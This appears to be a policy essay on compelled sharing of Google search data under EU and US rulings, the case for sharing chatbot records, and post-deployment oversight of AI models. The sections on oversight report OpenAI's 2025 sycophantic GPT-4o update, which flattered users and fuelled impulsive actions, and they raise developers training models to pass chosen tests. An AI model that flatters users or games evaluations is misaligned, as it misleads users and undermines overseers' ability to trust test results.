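The order covers any company that offers a search engine in the EU, even as part of a larger product. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, an applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search engine there for two years or, if it is younger than that, have raised more than €50 million. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by a high-risk country.

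Google argued that chatbots were virtual assistants rather than search engines. The Commission replied that a chatbot's search function finds, indexes and ranks web pages just as a search engine does.

Recipients will get most of the data Google collects to improve its own results, including the query, the user's region and type of device, the links on the page and their positions, what the user clicked and how long they stayed. The data will also cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-written answers. Google won't share its algorithms or the web addresses behind its ads. The data will come in daily batches, at least seven days after the search, and each company can receive them for up to five years.

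Google can charge for the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a return no higher than its cost of capital. It can add a margin for very large customers, such as those with a market value of at least €75 billion, and these may well include OpenAI. Google had wanted a price based on the data's value, which it estimated by one method at $20 billion to $25 billion.

Recipients may use the data only to improve search. A chatbot developer can train the component that finds and ranks web pages on it, but not the general-purpose language model that writes the answer. The order could help ChatGPT find better sources, but it won't improve the model's mathematics or programming. The EU Data Act similarly stops recipients from using a tractor's data to design a rival tractor.

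### How the anonymisation works

Suppose someone in Dublin searches for "bus from dundrum to red cow". Google's old rule would have dropped the query unless 30 people had typed that exact phrase. The Commission's method checks the parts of the query instead.

Google first deletes account names, internet addresses and the time of day. It then splits the query into words, names, addresses and numbers, and keeps the query only if more than 50 signed-in users used each part in searches over 13 months. It also drops the longest 5% of queries in each language. Next, Google checks that at least 1,000 users that day had the same language, region and type of device. If not, it replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record.

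Finally, Google may link up to three consecutive queries from the same person, and only if each grew out of the one before. This limit matters because a long search history can identify a person. In 2006 AOL released search logs with numbers in place of names, and journalists identified some users by reading each person's searches together.

Checking the parts separately removes only 10–20% of unique queries. To deal with the remaining risk, recipients must keep the data in a separate system, delete each record within 13 months, and not try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check recipients before they get access, within six months of first receiving data, and then every year.

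### Google's objections

Google said its security team needed less than two hours to link queries to named users under the Commission's April draft. The Commission replied that Google had spent at least two months on its tests, with 10 to 15 engineers and none of the safeguards that recipients must have. It also said Google had presented hand-picked worst cases.

The Commission's own experts used a language model to group queries by guessing which came from the same person. They examined the five most sensitive of 30,000 groups and could not directly identify anyone. Five groups is a small sample, and their report wrongly gave a 20% success rate for grouping very similar queries in one test, when the correct figure was about 50%. The results of the two sets of tests are compatible, since a determined team may be able to identify a few people even if identifying users at random is hard.

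The legal dispute is about whether contracts with the recipients can count toward making the data anonymous. Google argues that the technical steps alone must make identification practically impossible, because nobody can reliably catch a recipient who breaks a contract. The Commission relies on contracts to cover a small remaining risk. It also says the law requires anonymity only for the person searching, not for a celebrity named in the query. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* welcomes the changes since April but doubts that they meet the GDPR's standard, because a combination of common words can still be unique.

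Google also called the order an expropriation of its intellectual property, since rivals could learn from its rankings. The Commission replied that the Digital Markets Act names these kinds of data, and banned recipients from systematically copying Google's results. Google had campaigned hard against the draft and confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part in the Commission's public consultation. *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political* (Hirst, 2026) reported that the Trump administration also lobbied against the order. Yet the US government had itself asked a court to make Google share data.

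Google appealed the order to the EU's General Court on 29 September (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). It also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, citing a risk of serious harm to users' privacy, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early December.

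### Does Google have a reason to share good data?

A company that licenses a patent usually wants more customers, but Google can earn little from the data, and each recipient may become a stronger competitor. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, pricing at cost gives Google a strong incentive to delay or to make the data less useful, and rivals get no temporary access while the two sides settle the price.

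DuckDuckGo's Aurélien Mähl complains that recipients face strict audits while no outside auditor checks the filters and costs that Google reports. The Commission can audit Google's costs itself and fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Act. But a filter that removes slightly too much data would be hard to detect from outside Google.

Google had to finish the anonymised dataset by November 2026. As of early December, there seems to have been no public confirmation that it did. Final prices are due in January 2027, when sharing must begin, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

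Better data may still not bring rivals many users. Allcott and colleagues estimated that giving Bing all of Google's data would barely change Bing's market share. Chatbots, however, already have many users. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, so any improvement in its results would reach a large audience at once.

### The American judgment

In the United States, the duty to share comes from a court. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly through exclusive default-search contracts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains his December 2025 final judgment. The judgment requires Google to disclose information about its web index, share some user data, and supply search results and text ads that competitors can show their own users. Mehta refused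 to make Google sell Chrome or to require screens on which users choose a search engine.

Only "qualified competitors" get these benefits. They need adequate data security, regular audits and a plan to invest and compete, and they must not threaten national security. They have to requalify every year, which Mehta expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to do easily. AI developers can qualify because Mehta wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to AI products.

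A Technical Committee receives complaints about Google and recommends how often Google must release user data, what the licences should say and who qualifies. The committee needs candid information from Google's competitors to do this well, but they may not want Google to read it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May lets Google see information that the committee relied on for a recommendation, but not everything the committee considered. Google can ask for a competitor's business plan only if it believes in good faith that it needs the plan to decide whether to object.

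Google appealed in January 2026 and asked Mehta to postpone the data sharing until the appeal was over (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). It argued that people outside the case had an interest in what happened to their searches (MediaPost, *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). It is unclear whether Mehta granted the delay. The May order shows that preparations were continuing, and PPC Land described the appeal as still under way after the end of August.

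### What would change with chats and agents?

Requiring AI developers to share chatbot records would probably take a new law. The EU rule covers search engines whose owners the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and the American judgment is a remedy for conduct that a court found illegal. No court has made such a finding about an AI developer's use of its customers' conversations.

The Commission has been cautious even with Google's own chatbot. It decided that Gemini is one of the ways people use Google Search, but left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks. Google has to share only the first query of each AI Mode session.

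Conversations are much harder to anonymise than searches because they are longer. If each word or name had a 0.5% chance of being too rare to pass the Commission's test, a four-word query would pass 98% of the time, a 300-word prompt 22% of the time, and a 2,000-word conversation about once in 23,000. Cutting conversations into short pieces would let more text through, but a developer could no longer see how a user reacted as a long task went wrong. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, warned that even the search measures, as drafted in April, might not achieve anonymity in other cases.

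An agent's records can also contain a company's source code, contracts and customer files. AI developers generally can't train on their business customers' data without consent, and it would be odd to force them to give competitors data they aren't allowed to use themselves. A sharing duty would therefore exclude records of much of the most skilled work, unless those customers agreed.

The records also contain the developer's own secrets, because each conversation includes the model's answers. A competitor could train its own model on those answers, which is called distillation, so mandatory sharing would in effect legalize it. Anthropic treats the copying of a few million exchanges as an attack. Regulators could remove the answers and share only the prompts and users' reactions, but a thumbs-down is of little use without the answer it rates.

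Some records would also help criminals. Conversations in which people got a model to assist with a cyberattack would show others how to get past its safeguards. A regulator could exclude them, but competitors would then lack examples they need to fix the same weaknesses in their own models. Each extra copy of the data could also leak. If each of ten recipients had an independent 1% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach would be nearly 10%.

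Even after all this, the data might arrive too late for some uses. Cursor's training cycle for Composer takes about five hours, so seven-day-old records would come from a model more than 30 versions out of date. They would also contain reactions to another company's model, so a competitor couldn't use them as on-policy data. The records could still show what people ask for and where models fail.

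One way to reduce the privacy risk would be to keep the records in a secure facility and let competitors run their training software there. The company that owns the data should not run the facility. During the search case, the Commission's experts lost weeks to problems with a Google-hosted system, and the Commission later rejected giving rivals access only through Google.

### When does sharing help customers?

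The case for sharing is that data is cheap to copy and the original owner keeps its copy. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing all the data would remove the smaller firm's cost disadvantage, so the market would no longer have to tip toward one dominant firm.

Hagiu and Wright find that forced sharing can also leave customers worse off, because a firm has less reason to cut prices to win users if a rival will get those users' data anyway. A two-year example with invented numbers, loosely based on their model, shows how.

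Suppose an incumbent's product is worth $21 to each customer and an entrant's is worth $20, and neither costs anything to supply. Whichever firm serves the customers this year learns enough to make its product worth $10 more next year. If the entrant won them, it could charge $9 next year, the difference between its $30 product and the incumbent's $21 one. It would therefore lose up to $9 per customer now to win them, which makes its best offer worth $29. The incumbent has even more to gain from winning, so it matches that offer by selling at $8 below cost. Customers get $29 of value this year and $20 next year, when the incumbent only has to match the entrant's $20 product, for a total of $49.

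Suppose the law makes the incumbent, but not the entrant, share what it learns. If the incumbent wins this year, next year's products will be worth $31 and $30, so it will be able to charge only $1. It therefore has little reason to compete for customers this year, and its best offer is worth $22 to them. The entrant wins by matching that offer. Customers get $22 this year and $21 next year, for a total of $43, which is $6 less than they would get without sharing.

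The result reverses if the incumbent's product starts at $32. The entrant would still be behind after a year of learning, so if data isn't shared, it has no reason to cut its price, and customers get $20 each year. With sharing, they get $20 in the first year and $30 in the second, because the entrant's product is much better by then.

In this example, sharing helps when the leader is too far ahead to catch and hurts when the race is close. Search looks like the first situation, since Google has had more than 90% of the European market for years. AI looks more like the second, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had models within a few points of one another in November 2026. The example leaves out research spending and competition between free products, so it can't settle the question. But together with the privacy and security problems, it makes a general duty to share chatbot records hard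 to justify at present. The case for such a duty would be stronger if one developer stayed well ahead through several generations of models and experiments showed that its users' data were the reason.

### Other ways to limit a data advantage

Governments have other tools, which act on different links of the flywheel thesis.

| Tool | Link it acts on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory sharing | Rivals cannot get the same gain another way | Exposes private records and may weaken competition for users |
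| Merger review | Rivals cannot get the same gain another way | Does nothing about data a company gathers itself |
| Limits on default training | Use improves the model | Slows improvement for everyone |
| Portability duties | The gain brings more users | Moves only the records of people who ask |
| Publicly funded datasets | Rivals cannot get the same gain another way | Go out of date |

Regulators reviewing a merger can stop a company from buying data that its competitors need, or attach conditions to the purchase. When the Commission let Google buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, in 2020, it required Google to keep European users' health data out of its advertising business for ten years. A similar condition could keep an acquired company's interaction data out of the buyer's models, but this wouldn't always help competition. SpaceX was behind the leading developers when it bought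 Cursor, and stopping it from using Cursor's data might only have protected the leaders. Regulators would need to ask whether competitors could get similar data elsewhere, and whether the buyer was already ahead.

A rule that developers may train on chats only if users opt in would protect privacy, but it could either shrink or widen an incumbent's lead. Suppose the rule left both firms in the earlier worked example with a tenth of their data. If *k*, the amount of data that yields half of the possible gain, is 1 billion interactions, the incumbent's lead falls from 8.2 points to 1.6. If *k* is 10 million, the lead grows from 1.6 points to 8.2, because the incumbent still has plenty of data and the entrant no longer does. A regulator would need to know the learning curve to predict which will happen.

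Portability duties mainly help a challenger that already has a better product, because users are likely to transfer too few records to improve its model for all its users. Schwartz reports that since June 2026 a new duty of this kind has required Google to let users send their search data to authorised companies such as rewards platforms.

A publicly funded dataset would not require any company to hand over records. A government could pay people to use several chatbots and publish the conversations, if the chatbots' developers allowed others to train on the answers. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, about 50,000 examples from Chatbot Arena produced most of the gain. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, 50,000 examples would cost $1 million. If they went out of date in three months, as Meta's reward model did, four batches a year would cost $4 million, which is little compared with what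 developers spend on computing. But people are unlikely to include confidential work in conversations they know will be published, so the dataset would be weakest on the long professional tasks for which user data are hardest to replace.

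## What does private control of deployment data mean for oversight of AI?

Regulators and independent researchers, like competitors, lack interaction data. A developer can see how its model behaves with millions of people, while they mostly see test results and whatever the company chooses to publish. Even simple facts about how companies use people's chats can be hard to establish. King and colleagues had to work them out from privacy policies, and OpenAI alone had spread its terms over at least six documents. They concluded that four of the six companies they studied appear to train on children's chats.

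AI companies may be growing less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) rated the openness of 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed many of the criteria and added companies such as xAI. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they used to publish.

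### What developers publish about use

Anthropic's Clio, described in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), is the best-documented way to report on use without exposing conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones, and discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and analysts see only what passes a final check for private information.

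Anthropic used Clio to analyze a million consumer conversations and found that more than 10% were about building web and mobile apps. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so a million would cost roughly $490. That cost shouldn't stop other developers from publishing similar figures. Tamkin and colleagues instead give competition as a reason not to publish, because usage data can show rivals who a company's customers are.

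OpenAI published a comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, with the Harvard economist David Deming in September 2025. It found that more than 70% of messages on consumer plans were unrelated to work.

Outsiders can't check much of what Anthropic reports about how people use Claude. Anthropic ran its own tests of Clio, the tool it uses to analyze Claude conversations. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and an audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions. Other researchers can try the method on public chats, but they can't rerun it on Claude's traffic or see which groups of conversations Anthropic left out.

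The studies also leave out business customers, and therefore much of the most skilled work. Clio cannot detect rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, or prove that something isn't happening. Its privacy protections have no mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from summaries like these.

### Is the tested model the one people use?

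A safety test covers one version of a product, but a developer can change the model, its hidden instructions or its safety filters without changing the product's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether outsiders could connect published tests to the models that nine developers were serving. Seven developers published numerical safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, though some of its figures came from other internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model in service was the one in the report.

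Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven developers that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version was answering at a given time. DeepSeek documented ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in nineteen months, so programmers who used that name got different models over time.

One person did all the scoring, and a colleague then audited the evidence. The main finding is still fairly secure, because a single counterexample would disprove it and the researchers looked for one and found none. The problem also looks solvable, since Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, gives each version a code that changes if the version's contents change. A tester can use the code to confirm later that the version is still the same.

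Contracts can also restrict outside testing. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, and five other developers forbid customers to use their services to build competing products, a restriction that Abraham and Bucknall think could also cover benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would do the same to a university.

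Continuous training makes the problem worse. With Composer's five-hour training cycle, about 67 cycles would pass during a two-week audit. Small updates can also add up. Suppose a regulator required a new audit whenever an update changed at least 5% of a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. A developer whose updates each changed 0.1% would never need one, although as many as 5% of the answers could be different after 50 updates, or about ten days. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare each version with the last fully audited one.

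### When does an update need fresh testing?

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer's duties continue after it releases a model. The European Commission's guidelines count later development as part of the same model's life, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The developer must therefore update its documentation after each change.

A company that modifies somebody else's model faces a different test, based on whether it used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that few modifications are likely to use that much, yet much smaller ones have quickly changed what a model can do. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, although it is easy to count.

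A voluntary code of practice sets more detailed rules for the most advanced models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the text, companies that sign must reassess a model if they have reason to think a change, such as further post-training, has "materially undermined" their case that its risks are acceptable. If they made the change deliberately, they must finish the reassessment before release. Each company must also update its report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

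The code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. A company that updates its model every few hours can't complete a full risk assessment each time, so it has a strong incentive to decide that no single update is material. The code also calls for lighter, automated tests at points the developer chooses, and these are much easier to fit into a fast training cycle.

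Abraham and Bucknall propose three clearer triggers. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller shift in answers to a large set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to another component, such as a safety filter, would go into a public log. Developers might train their models to do well on the chosen tests, so the researchers suggest changing the questions regularly or keeping some secret.

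### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

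A small change in how rewards are weighted can change which answer training favours, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.9 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval counts for 30% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.78 to 0.76. If approval counts for 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.74, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

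The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and completed the release on 25 April. Two days later, it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

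OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would announce subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try new versions early. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

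Long-term satisfaction may not be a reliable safeguard either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A developer that judged its model by how often people came back, as Meta did with its AI characters, could therefore end up rewarding flattery.

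Feedback buttons are also a poor way for the public to influence a model. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and analysed the product's feedback features. It argues that these features encourage quick, individual ratings of single answers and discourage discussion between users. A user can easily report a wrong answer, but has no comparable way to join others in objecting to how the product treats them all.

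The episode shows how much outsiders depend on a company's candour. Anyone could see that ChatGPT had started flattering users, but only OpenAI could link the change to a new reward signal, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's explanation.

### What developers catch by watching real use

Still, OpenAI learned the extent of the problem by monitoring live use and reversed the update within days. A regulator that restricted this monitoring too tightly could make such faults last longer.

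Monitoring also reveals misuse that no single conversation would. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but Anthropic's staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. An outside auditor who could only question the model would not have found this network.

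Anthropic has also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety filters. The filters wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players who were discussing monsters' combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic prohibits. Finding both kinds of error helps the company block more harmful requests without blocking harmless ones.

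For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off some of Clio's privacy protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A government with the same access could look up who had asked about a protest or an abortion. Most oversight doesn't require such access, because a regulator usually needs to know only how often a problem occurs and what the developer did about it. The regulator can ask for individual conversations when it investigates a specific harm.

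### What each remedy would reveal

| Remedy | What overseers would learn | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Serious harms that the developer has linked to its model | Gradual or unrecognised harms |
| Regulator access | Internal tests and records that the regulator requests | Problems it doesn't know to ask about |
| Vetted researcher access | Patterns across many users | Data that privacy rules or business contracts exclude |
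| Voluntary donation of chats | Whole conversations, with the user's consent | How people who don't volunteer use the product |
| Logs of training changes | When the model changed, and which data and rewards changed | The effect on users |

The EU code already requires companies that sign it to report incidents. Once they know their model was involved, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines suit sudden events, but a model that made millions of people slightly more stubborn might never produce a reportable incident.

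Under the code, companies also promise outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These terms improve on contracts that discourage testing, but they don't give evaluators records of how people use the models. Evaluators could therefore measure how readily a model flatters a test user, but not how many real users it has flattered.

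Researchers could study a developer's deployment records in a secure facility, where they would run approved analyses and take away only totals. An independent body would need to check that the developer had not removed inconvenient records first. One possible model is the technical committee in the American case against Google, which can examine confidential information. Without such a check, researchers would have to rely on records the developer controls, like farmers whose repair payments depend on Deere's own records.

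Researchers can study donated chats without going through the developer, but donors may not be typical users. Tamkin and colleagues found that two public collections of chats did not match the way people used Claude. WildChat, which came from people who agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT, contained many requests to write prompts for image generators. LMSYS-Chat-1M contained more attempts to test what models could do.

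Small samples also miss rare problems. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a study of 80 donors has only about an 8% chance of including anyone it affects, while a study of 10,000 would include about ten. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling reports from individual users. That should find rare faults more efficiently, provided that people recognise them as faults, but users who enjoy being flattered, for example, probably won't report it.

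Logs of training changes are probably the best place to start, because they need not contain anyone's conversations. In April 2025, a regulator could have learned from a confidential log that OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to the reward and had no test for sycophancy, and could then have asked for one. Developers would object that their choice of rewards is a trade secret, which is a good reason to keep the full log confidential but not to withhold it from the regulator.

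### Would fewer developers be easier to oversee?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

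The office's model evaluation unit has only 36 staff, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100, and assumed the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies. A staff of 36 is about seven people per company if there are five companies, and two or three if there are 15. A market with fewer leading developers would let a small regulator examine each one more closely.

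But the regulator would lose useful comparisons. If five developers report how often their models flatter users, the regulator can spot an implausibly low figure, but with only one developer it would have no other figures to compare. When there are several developers, they also test one another's products and have a reason to publicise faults, and an employee who reports wrongdoing has somewhere else to work.

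Customers who have alternatives can also demand openness. The three most open companies in Wan and colleagues' index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which often compare suppliers carefully. Five of the largest developers scored in the middle. The index covers only thirteen companies, too few to show that demanding customers explain the top scores. Still, a dominant developer would have less need to satisfy its customers.

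Dominance would also make it harder for the regulator to use its strongest penalty, restricting a model. Restricting one of several similar chatbots would inconvenience its users for a few days while they switched. If hospitals, schools and government offices all depended on a single developer's model, the regulator would hesitate to restrict it, and the developer would know that.
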